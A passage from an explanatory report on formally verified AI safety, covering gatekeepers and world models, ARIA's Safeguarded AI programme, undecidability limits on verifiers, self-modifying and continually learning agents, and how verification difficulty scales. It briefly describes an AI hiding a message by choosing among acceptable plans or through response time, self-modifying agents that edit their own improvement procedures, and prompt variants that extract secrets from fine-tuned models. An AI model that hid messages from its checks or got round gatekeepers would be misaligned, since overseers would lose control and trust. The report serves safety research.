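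The 2023 proposal is also less neutral about architecture. Tegmark and Omohundro would let any system suggest actions, but they expected the powerful programs people eventually deployed to be mostly something other than neural networks. Neural networks would learn useful algorithms, and other tools would turn these into ordinary code with proofs. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy case in which software extracted a Python program from a network trained to add numbers, and a verification tool proved the program correct. He also proposed outlawing AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds, which the law already requires for new medicines.

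### The trouble with world models

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harms people fear most happen in the physical and social world. His first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that bugs wouldn't make the onboard software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect verification of the code would leave about 80% of the risk.

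DNA synthesis is harder. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of a single cell of two billion atoms, and they chose an unusually simple cell to make this possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a virus in a human body would also require accurate starting data. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

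Misinformation may be harder still. A chatbot's answer can end up in a private email or a political speech, so the modeller doesn't know whose beliefs to model. Even an authentic photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing software, and says he likes formal verification. But in his view, a developer who uses a world model still has to convince everyone that the model matches reality, and he would rather developers spent that time asking directly what could go wrong. He said that demanding proof that synthetic DNA is safe for humans amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. He also doubts that verified software can compete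 with machine learning.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave two answers. The first is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, the world must be predictable enough to model adequately. But an attacker only has to predict that one plan will probably work, whereas a verifier has to be right about every plan it approves, including its side effects. Their better answer is that any approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so that regulators and outside experts can dispute them.

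### What the replies rescue

In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Omohundro agreed with Hatfield-Dodds that proving bounds on the behaviour of a whole transformer is unlikely to be practical. He said this is why the proposals use "gatekeepers". A gatekeeper stands between the AI and the world, and lets an action through only if it comes with a valid proof.

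He also wrote that in his and Tegmark's proposal, a biosafety board, not a machine, would decide which DNA is safe. The board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper would stop the synthesis machine from making anything else. A program can compare a sequence with a list, and engineers could prove that it does so correctly. They would also need secure hardware so that nobody could bypass the check.

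This preserves the claim that a machine can provably follow a rule about DNA, but not the 2023 paper's stronger claim that the designs themselves would be provably safe for humans, because the board now makes that judgement. If the board permits a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it with a valid proof of compliance. A scientist who invents a useful new sequence also has to wait for approval. The narrower version would still help a great deal against an AI that tried to order a known pathogen, whatever that AI's architecture.

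Ammann defends a more ambitious kind of check. She argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything that could really happen and possibly more. For example, a model can place a correct upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value.

One proposed check for a virus is whether it can enter human cells. A program would model whether any protein the virus encodes could interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If none could, the virus couldn't infect anyone, so there would be no need to simulate a human body. The test would also reject some harmless sequences, including useful gene therapies.

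This answers Dickson's claim that only a full simulation would do, because one can often bound an outcome without predicting it in detail. It doesn't yet prove anything about any virus. The model of protein interactions would itself have to be sound, meaning that it never missed a pair that could let the virus in, and only experiments can support that claim. The check also covers only one route to harm, and Dickson mentions another, in which someone uses gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells. Ammann acknowledges that her wider plan for biological defence, which builds on this check, is too hard for current capabilities.

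Hatfield-Dodds answered that it is "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound approximations are feasible. A vacuous model allows anything to happen, so it is sound, but no useful action can pass a check against it. In the wages example, a model that allowed a bill of any size to arrive at any time would block every purchase. The disagreement is about whether anyone can make a model cautious enough to be sound and precise enough for useful plans to pass. This seems to depend on the domain. Engineers already do this for some aircraft controllers, but nobody has done it for human biology.

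Monitoring a system while it runs is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor tests whether the model still fits. Hatfield-Dodds's remark that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless is therefore too strong. However, a monitor helps only when its warning comes early enough to prevent the harm. That is possible with a car, which a backup controller can slow down, but not with a virus that has already been released.

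An AI could also manipulate people by hiding a message in a plan that passes every check. If 1,024 plans are acceptable, the AI's choice among them can carry up to ten bits of information. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then only answer or refuse, which conveys one bit. Readers pointed out that the AI's response time could also carry information, and asked how much valuable work has a provably unique solution.

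Ammann thinks the framework suits domains that science understands well and that aren't chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She thinks it suits problems that depend on individual people's actions less well, and she doesn't consider it a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended. So the framework covers every kind of AI system but only some uses, and it has the same trouble with chatbots whatever their architecture.

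### The British test

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tested these ideas with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It was meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. The programme had strands for mathematical theory and tools, machine learning, and applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) describes a plan to fund the machine learning strand through a single award to a major research effort.

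ARIA never made the main award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire by default most of the abilities that the specialised research was meant to develop. He already thought it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant, so ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed and moved the £18 million to the tools.

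In the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, gave a second reason for changing course. Timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications and turned first to cybersecurity. According to Ammann's programme page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This is a serious problem for gatekeepers, however good the mathematics, because they protect people only from systems that have to go through them. Someone with an unrestricted copy of an equally capable model can avoid the gatekeeper.

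None of these reasons implies that the verification methods failed. But the new focus does fit the critics' view of where proofs work best, because software interacts mostly with other software and with hardware that people designed. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An American military programme set a good precedent by using verified components, including the seL4 operating-system core, on real vehicles. The components held up when teams of professional attackers tried to break in, even on a helicopter with a crew. However, cancelling the second phase of physical applications means that Dalrymple's programme will provide less evidence on whether world models can handle messier surroundings. One first-phase team did interview more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical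 supply chains, and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

### A common modelling language

The theory strand concerns a practical obstacle to any universal framework, which is that different kinds of system are modelled in different mathematical languages. Engineers describe a moving aircraft with differential equations, a computer protocol with discrete states and a queue with random processes. A real system may combine all of these with a neural network, and nobody can state or prove a property of the whole system if each part has its own modelling language.

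Ammann describes the aim as a common substrate in which people can express and combine these languages. It should allow state spaces that are continuous or infinite-dimensional, and dynamics that are deterministic, random or nondeterministic. In a nondeterministic model, the possible outcomes are listed without probabilities. The substrate should also hold the specifications and the certificates. Defining what a neural network means in the language is not very difficult, because neural networks are mathematically continuous functions, which the language has to include anyway. The practical difficulty is preserving the structure of their calculations so that verification software can use it. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most of today's databases.

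The main candidate for covering every kind of system comes from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things compose. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) describes systems through their interfaces, the ways those interfaces connect, and maps between systems. A heated room, for example, has a temperature that changes continuously. Its interface takes "heater on" or "heater off" as input and gives the temperature as output. A thermostat has only two states, and its interface takes the temperature as input and gives "heater on" or "heater off" as output. Connecting the two produces a new system, which can itself become part of a model of a building.

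A map can relate a detailed model of the room to a simpler one. The "double" in the name refers to two ways of combining things, connecting systems and following one map with another. The theory makes these compatible, so if someone simplifies each part in a way that agrees at the interfaces, the simplified parts form a valid simplification of the whole. This is useful when the architecture changes. A company could replace the thermostat with a neural controller that had the same interface and keep its model of the room, but it would need a new proof about the controller.

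The theory is still incomplete in ways that matter for safety. The worked examples of Libkind and Myers include deterministic machines and Petri nets, which are diagrams of how resources move and change. World models also need to represent uncertainty. In *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, Wang (2025) noted that earlier treatments of nondeterministic systems had trouble defining their trajectories, or paths over time. Wang proposed a construction that handles them, but called the use of such models for safer AI "still hypothetical". A shared language also can't fill gaps in the science. It would let biologists describe precisely how a protein behaves, but they would still have to discover that behaviour through research.

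ARIA originally funded many teams with different formalisms, and Myers was supposed to integrate them. The mathematician John Baez reported in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that all but a few teams had been cut off from the main project and could now pursue their own interests. The project kept the theory of Libkind and Myers, a software core for programming with categories, and some example applications. Baez expected a 300-page account of how everything fits together by September 2026. A participant quoted in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) said much of the work combines existing methods and the main novelty is doing it all at once.

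So far the results are mainly theory and early software. *ACT for modeling* reports that developers are building some of the ideas into CatColab, a platform where scientists can construct models together. In May 2026, Ammann still described a reference definition of the common language as a goal of the programme. In August, Nachmany's *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS* (2026) presented work on adding logic to the framework. The framework needs this logic for people to state specifications in the same language as their models.

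## Do undecidability theorems rule out a general verifier?

The definition of a Guaranteed Safe AI system includes a verifier that accepts any policy and any world model. If a policy can be any computer program, Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no verifier can always return an exact answer. This theorem and related ones are correct, but they imply much less about any one AGI than several researchers have concluded. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues from computability theory that nobody can write a program that reliably contains a superintelligent AI. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably.

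### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program does, such as "never places an order above £10,000", but not properties of how its code is written, such as "has fewer than 100 lines". The theorem states that if some programs have a property of the first kind and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it correctly in every case. If one did, someone could write a contrary program that reads the text of any program p and uses the algorithm to find out whether p finishes when given its own text. The contrary program then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops at once if the answer is no. When it is given its own text, it does the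 opposite of the algorithm's answer, so that answer is wrong.

Now suppose a company claims to have a perfect verifier for the rule about orders. Take any program M and any input w, and write this purchasing program:

```
def buyer(request):
    run(M, w)        # might never finish
    return 20000     # size of the order in pounds
```

If M finishes on w, the buyer places an order for £20,000 and breaks the rule. If M runs forever, the buyer never orders anything, so it obeys the rule. A verifier that was always right about programs like this one would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for other properties of behaviour. If a program that never answers has the property, the last line must make the program lack it, and vice versa.

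M could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Anyone verifying the buyer would then have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. So even a three-line program can be very hard to verify, and this difficulty is not specific to AI.

### The argument from finite machines

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the most thorough recent case against a general verifier in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He argues that no verifier of general AI can be infallible (what this report calls "sound"), complete and tractable (reasonably fast) at once.

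For systems with infinitely many possible inputs, he relies on Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic and axioms that a program can list leaves some true statements unprovable. A verifier that looks for proofs in one such formal system will therefore fail to verify some safe systems.

One reply is that real computers have finitely many states, so in principle one could check them all. Gumbau Mezquita answers with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in this logic, whether it is true in all finite structures, or even list exactly the statements that are.

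The proof also uses the halting problem. A run of a program M can be laid out as a table with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. We can write a statement requiring that the top row holds M's starting state, that each row follows from the one above by M's rules, and that M has stopped in some row. Some finite table satisfies this statement exactly when M eventually stops. An algorithm that could recognise every statement that no finite table satisfies would therefore recognise every program that runs forever.

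Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one AGI on one fixed finite machine can be checked in principle. But he thinks an AGI needs a guarantee that covers all possible finite hardware configurations, because it may modify itself into any of them, and he considers such a guarantee impossible. He also shows that checking even one machine is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If such problems have no fast general solution, as is usually assumed, a verifier must sometimes be wrong, give no answer or take far too long.

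This conclusion is correct, but people who build verifiers already live with it. Bound propagation, for example, is sound and fast but not complete.

### Systems built to stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that Rice's theorem rules out a verifier for arbitrary AI systems. They argue that developers can still start from a few components with proven properties and combine them, in ways that preserve those properties, to produce infinitely many systems with guarantees.

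The main example is a filter. A judge function J(i, o) returns "true" if the output o is acceptable for the input i. The system runs its model, passes the output to the judge, and replaces any rejected output with a fixed output that the judge accepts. Every output that leaves the system is therefore acceptable according to J, whatever the model is.

The filter only works if the model stops, because otherwise the judge has no output to evaluate. A network with a fixed number of layers always stops, but a language model that generates text might not, because it continues until it produces an end marker. Developers therefore cap the number of tokens. An agent runs this loop inside another loop. Some reasoning methods prolong the inner loop, for example by replacing the model's signal that it has finished thinking with the word "Wait". Melo and colleagues suggest using one counter to force the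 whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

They also suggest giving the system a utility function with a time cost that eventually outweighs any reward. This is a weaker safeguard than a counter in ordinary code, which works regardless of what the system pursues. The time cost works only if the system pursues that utility function, and whether a trained system does so is part of what needs proving.

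Melo and colleagues go on to claim that alignment becomes decidable once a system is certain to halt. That is too strong unless the possible inputs are also limited. Consider another purchasing program:

```
def buyer(n):
    if finishes_within(M, w, n):   # run M for at most n steps
        return 20000
    return 100
```

This program stops for every n, but it obeys the £10,000 rule for every n only if M runs forever. A perfect verifier for programs that always stop is therefore just as impossible as one for all programs. The example in their paper avoids this because the input has a fixed length of L bits, which leaves 2ᴸ inputs to try. They acknowledge that trying every input is usually intractable, and that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned. The filter avoids the search because it examines only the outputs the system produces.

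Gumbau Mezquita replies to them that halting makes each finite system checkable but gives no guarantee across all finite configurations. This is a fair objection to exhaustive search, but it doesn't apply to the filter, because the proof that every output passes the judge is a short argument about a few lines of code. The proof holds on any machine that runs the code correctly, for inputs of any length. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that settles every statement about finite structures, but people routinely prove particular statements about all finite structures, such as that the sum of any finite list of even numbers is even.

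### One algorithm for everything, or one proof

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that correctly decides, for every program, whether a claim such as "this program never orders more than £10,000" is true, but it doesn't rule out a proof of that claim for a particular program. Omohundro has made this point in defence of provably safe systems, arguing that designers don't need to verify software in general because they can design their own software to be easy to verify.

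A sound verifier can also accept any program as input, as long as it may answer "unknown". Such a verifier must fail to certify infinitely many safe programs. If it missed only finitely many, someone could add those to a list of exceptions and get the perfect verifier that Rice's theorem rules out.

How much this matters depends on whether developers can find a safe program that does the same job and that the verifier accepts. They always can if a judge function can check the rule one output at a time. They add a filter that runs the judge on each output and blocks any that it rejects. If the original program is safe, the filter never blocks anything, so the new program does exactly what the old one did. The new program has a short safety proof even if nobody can prove the original safe. For rules of this kind, Rice's theorem therefore doesn't stop developers from verifying a program with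 any given safe behaviour, although running the judge takes time. The filter doesn't help with a rule such as "never mislead the supervisor", because nobody knows how to write the judge.

Gumbau Mezquita argues more broadly that a general AI must be able to carry out any computation, and that this ability makes it impossible to verify. But a system can run arbitrary programs and still have proven limits. An operating-system core such as seL4 runs whatever programs its users load, and its proof covers how the core responds to them. Similarly, a company can prove that a purchasing account enforces its spending limit without predicting what the agent using it will do.

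He also argues that any verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only finitely many behaviours, so a system could always misbehave in a case the verifier hasn't checked. This is true of testing, but a verifier that reads the program can use a proof to cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, the proof that 2x₁ is at most 2 covers every real number x₁ between −1 and 1 without trying any of them.

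A related argument, from Gumbau Mezquita, is that only another AGI could fully audit an AGI, and that this second AGI would need a third to audit it, and so on forever. This is a problem for plans in which AI systems judge each other's behaviour by intelligence alone, but less so if the AGI has to supply proofs, because a small, fixed proof checker can check them.

The theorems matter most when someone receives a finished system that nobody designed to be checked, such as a large trained network. Even if the network is safe, there is no guarantee that a proof of its safety exists or that anyone could find one. The likely difficulty of the search depends partly on the network's architecture.

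### Certifying the next version

The discussion so far assumes a fixed program, but an AGI might rewrite its own code. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a function Φ that maps the text of the current program to the text of the next. He proves that, for a broad class of such functions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the modification preserves its safe or unsafe status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

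From this he concludes that even if everyone knows the current version is safe, no algorithm can predict whether the next one will be. His own illustration shows that this doesn't follow. In it, the required property is that a program answers every input, and the modification makes the program answer only the input 0. If the current version has the property, the next version lacks it, so prediction is easy. The undecidable question is whether the current version has the property.

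The conclusion is still true for some modification rules. Suppose a purchasing program always orders £100 of paper, and its file also contains the text of a program M and an input w, neither of which it uses. The modification rule replaces the purchasing program with the first `buyer` program above, using that M and w. The current version is obviously safe. Whether the next version is safe depends on whether M ever finishes on w, and no algorithm can determine that for every M and w.

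Gumbau Mezquita also says that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he regards as no longer general. This goes too far, because a purchasing agent could learn about new suppliers forever while an unchanged piece of code enforced its spending limit, and the proof about the limit would last as long as that code did. He concedes something close to this when he says that his theorem may no longer apply if developers restrict the permitted modifications to a small fixed set, though the system then loses some capacity to improve itself.

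### The Gödel machine

One way to restrict modifications is to require a proof for each. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical system that does this. It starts with an ordinary program for its task, a second program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting software, what is known about the environment, and a utility function u that the machine should maximise.

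The search program generates candidate rewrites, together with attempted proofs about them. It looks for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the current program running)

When the machine finds a proof of the target theorem, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the search program. The value of keeping the current program running includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. The proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, so the machine doesn't accept a small improvement that would prevent a larger one.

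Schmidhuber was not very worried by Rice's theorem. The theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. The machine also only needs to prove which of the two utilities is higher, without calculating either. It may be easy to prove, for instance, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment the change takes. The machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful.

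The design does not guarantee safety. A proved rewrite is better than the current program according to u, but nobody has proved that the starting program was safe, and a u that leaves out some kind of harm won't prevent it. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If they misdescribe the environment, for example, a proved improvement could make things worse. A designer who cared mainly about safety could require a different theorem, such as "the new program never exceeds the spending limit".

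### Trusting a successor

A deeper difficulty arises when the new program will also make decisions by proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this in 2013 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* introduced their paper on agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this "tiling" because the design repeats from one generation to the next like a pattern of tiles.

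Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T and takes an action a only if T proves that a is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but has more computing power. The agent can't predict everything a cleverer successor will do, so it has to argue in general terms. Whatever the successor does, T will have proved it safe, and therefore it will be safe. The word "therefore" requires T to prove, for every action a,

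(T proves that a is safe) → (a is safe)

No useful T can prove the line above for every action, because of a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Löb showed that if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T already proves A. So if T could prove the line for every action, it would prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. The agent can therefore trust the successor's proof that an action is safe only if it could have proved this itself.

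Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A" but doesn't prove A. Adding "A is false" to T as an axiom gives a consistent system, because T doesn't prove A. But the new system can deduce that T doesn't prove A, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules this out, so T must prove A.

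The agent could give its successor a weaker formal system whose reliability T can prove. That successor would have to give its own successor a still weaker system, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before instead of improving on it.

*Vingean Reflection* by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), addresses the wider question of how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions. A more recent approach, in *Understanding Trust* by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), does not require certainty. It builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that maximises expected utility needs only to expect its successor to do well.

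Demski and colleagues prove two simple results about updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. In one version, the agent chooses a plan for all situations at once, and it never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, provided outcomes depend only on its outward behaviour. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in advance has no later self to trust. In the other version, the agent decides one action at a time, and the proof needs a further assumption, which they call "bold and unjustifiable", that its separate decisions fit together well. They present all their results as sketches and write that such theorems are still far from giving significant practical advice.

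Even a perfect result of this kind would show only that an agent has no reason to change, which is desirable only if it started out safe.

Löb's obstacle also has a limited scope. It affects an agent that must approve its successor's future decisions without seeing the proofs. If a fixed checker outside the agent examines each proof before the agent acts on it, nobody has to prove inside T that T is reliable. People do have to trust T, but they can do so for the same reasons they trust ordinary mathematics. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes a similar arrangement for programs that inspect and change themselves. Each modification must carry a proof, so one can prove properties of the whole system even though its code changes.

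### Tests in place of proofs

Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, say that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, an extra tool may help an AI coding agent or confuse it, depending on which language model it uses. Their system therefore still modifies itself, but it tests its changes instead of proving them beneficial.

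The system starts with one simple coding agent. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It first attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it passes those, and the best performers attempt 200 in total.

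Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents left the language model unchanged and improved the tools and procedures around it, for instance by making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The improvements carried over to a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19% with the original agent and 59.5% with the evolved one. Two of the changes that led to the best agent had temporarily lowered the score, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them.

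This is good evidence that tests can guide self-improvement, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose someone added 200 safety tests and an agent passed them all. If the tests were a random sample of the situations the agent would meet, this would show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 1.5% of those situations. An agent that placed a thousand orders could still break the rules about 15 times. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks leave out something important, self-modification could make the problem worse with each generation.

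Gumbau Mezquita describes the worst case, in which testers add one new test at every stage, and each version of the system behaves correctly on all the tests so far but wrongly on the next one. The system is never safe, even though it gets a perfect score at every stage. He doesn't claim that this is likely to happen by accident, but it shows that an unbroken record of perfect scores proves nothing about untested inputs.

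Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every change, and found no sign of harmful behaviour. Their agents also couldn't alter the outer program that chose and tested them. Some other systems have fewer fixed parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task, so any check on a new version would have to interrupt the work.

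### Systems that keep learning

A system can also change without rewriting its code, by continuing to adjust its weights after release. We can model such a system as a fixed program that includes the learning rule and treats the weights as data. The program takes the current weights and an input, and returns an output and new weights. A specification then has to hold for all the weights the system could reach.

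One option is to verify each update before the system uses it. Until verification finishes, the system either waits or keeps using its old weights. If it switches to the new weights immediately, an unverified version acts until the verifier finishes. For a large network that learns from every conversation, complete verification after each one would be far too slow.

Proving that each new version stays close to the previous one may take less work than verifying it from scratch, but small changes add up. Suppose the verified version never places an order above £9,900, the limit is £10,000, and each update can change any order by up to £10. The original proof then covers ten updates, after which somebody has to verify the system afresh.

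The other option is to prove once that no permitted update can break the rule. For this one needs an invariant, a property I of the weights that satisfies three conditions:

- I(θ₀): the initial weights θ₀ have the property.
- I(θ) → I(update(θ, d)) for all weights θ and all data d: if the weights have the property, they still have it after any permitted update.
- I(θ) → safe(θ): any weights with the property give a safe system.

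By induction, every version is then safe, however long the system keeps learning. Suppose an agent orders θ × q pounds' worth of parts, where q is the number of parts it needs (always between 0 and 200) and θ is a price per part that it learns from experience. If the update rule forces θ back into the range from 0 to 50 whenever it falls outside, no order can exceed £10,000, whatever the agent learns and whatever data it learns from.

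A useful invariant is much harder to find when there are millions of weights. Limits on every weight are easy to enforce, but for a deep network they usually imply only very loose limits on the output. A fixed filter after the network is often a better choice, because its proof doesn't depend on the weights. It must also be proved that the updates can't alter the filter, the update rule or the memory that stores both. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar design for self-modifying agents, in which an unmodifiable part can evaluate the rest of the agent and halt it.

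Nobody knows how to write either the filter or the invariant for a rule about honesty. A developer who wants a continually learning system to remain honest can test each new version or stop the system from learning.

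## How does the difficulty of checking vary with the architecture?

The architecture doesn't affect the difficulty of checking if the verifier can only run the model on chosen inputs. Suppose such a verifier has to show that no ten-token prompt makes a language model reveal a password. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound verifier of this kind must try them all in the worst case. If it skips one, it can't distinguish a safe model from one that behaves identically except on that prompt. At a billion prompts per second, the check would take about 3 × 10³³ years.

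Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how often partial checks miss leaks. They trained versions of two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to memorise made-up secrets and then to refuse to reveal them. For each of 48 pairs of a secret and a model version, they tried all 4,096 combinations of eight options for each of four prompt features, such as the wording of the request and the form of the answer. In 30 of the 48 pairs, at least one prompt extracted the secret. An auditor who tried 256 prompts at random would on average have found no leak in 41% of those 30. Where only one prompt worked, the auditor would have needed 3,892 prompts for a 95% chance of finding it. When Feng and Stiller ran the prompts in batches of eight instead of one at a time, the verdict on one pair changed, so the result of even a complete check may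 hold for only one way of running the model.

A verifier that can read the model's weights may do far better. Take a very simple transformer with one attention head, which computes a weighted average of values from the ten positions in the prompt. Suppose that the model reveals the password when this average exceeds some number c. Write vᵢ for the value at position i and bᵢ for its weight, which is always positive. The model leaks if

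(b₁v₁ + … + b₁₀v₁₀) / (b₁ + … + b₁₀) > c

or equivalently, after multiplying out, if

b₁(v₁ − c) + … + b₁₀(v₁₀ − c) > 0

How hard a model is to check depends on how its parts combine information. If each term depends only on the token at its own position, the verifier can find the most dangerous token for each position separately. This takes 10 × 100,000 = one million small calculations instead of 10⁵⁰ runs. But if the model adds up the averages of two heads, this method fails, because the most dangerous token for one average may be much less dangerous for the other.

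### The satisfiability problem

Researchers compare architectures using a simplified verification query called satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any input makes a model produce a given output, such as 1. To put a safety question in this form, we attach a small component that outputs 1 whenever the model breaks the safety rule. The model is safe if no input gives 1. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) uses this problem because almost every non-trivial verification task contains it. If satisfiability is hard for some architecture, checking a richer specification is at least as hard.

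Complexity classes group problems by how much time or memory it takes to solve them as they get bigger. Time or memory is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square.

- NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes.
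- NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the certificate can be exponentially long and so can the time to check it.
- EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with exponential memory.
- A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

Each of the four classes contains the ones listed before it. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

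All known algorithms for NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case, but nobody has proved that they must. This is the P versus NP question, which *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) described as still unsolved in late November. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so even a proof that P = NP wouldn't make them easy.

A "yes" to the satisfiability problem means that the model can break the rule, and an input that makes it do so is the certificate. The model is safe if the answer is "no", which may have no short certificate. Feng and Stiller prove that if every safe model had one, NP would equal co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have certificates that are quick to check. Most experts believe the two classes differ, in which case some safe models have no short proof of safety.

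### Logic inside a small network

A feedforward network passes numbers once through a series of layers. In the most common kind, each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get z, then outputs ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

Units like this can encode logic puzzles. A standard NP-complete problem gives a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. One unit can test this clause:

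ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) = ReLU(c − a − b)

The result is 1 if a and b are false and c is true, which is the only way to violate the clause. It is 0 for the other seven combinations.

A network's inputs can also be fractions, and setting every variable to ½ would satisfy every three-part clause without solving the puzzle. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) prevents this with two more units for each variable:

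ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½)

This is the distance between a and ½. For inputs between 0 and 1, it reaches its maximum of ½ only when a is 0 or 1. The network adds up these distances and subtracts the results of the clause units. With n variables, its output never exceeds n/2, and it equals n/2 only if the inputs are a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that proves the output always stays below n/2 therefore also proves that the puzzle has no solution. The network needs only one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output).

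*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof that this kind of verification is NP-complete, and traced the difficulty to the number of ReLU units. If we know which units are on (their input is positive) and which are off, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible on-off patterns.

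### Results by architecture

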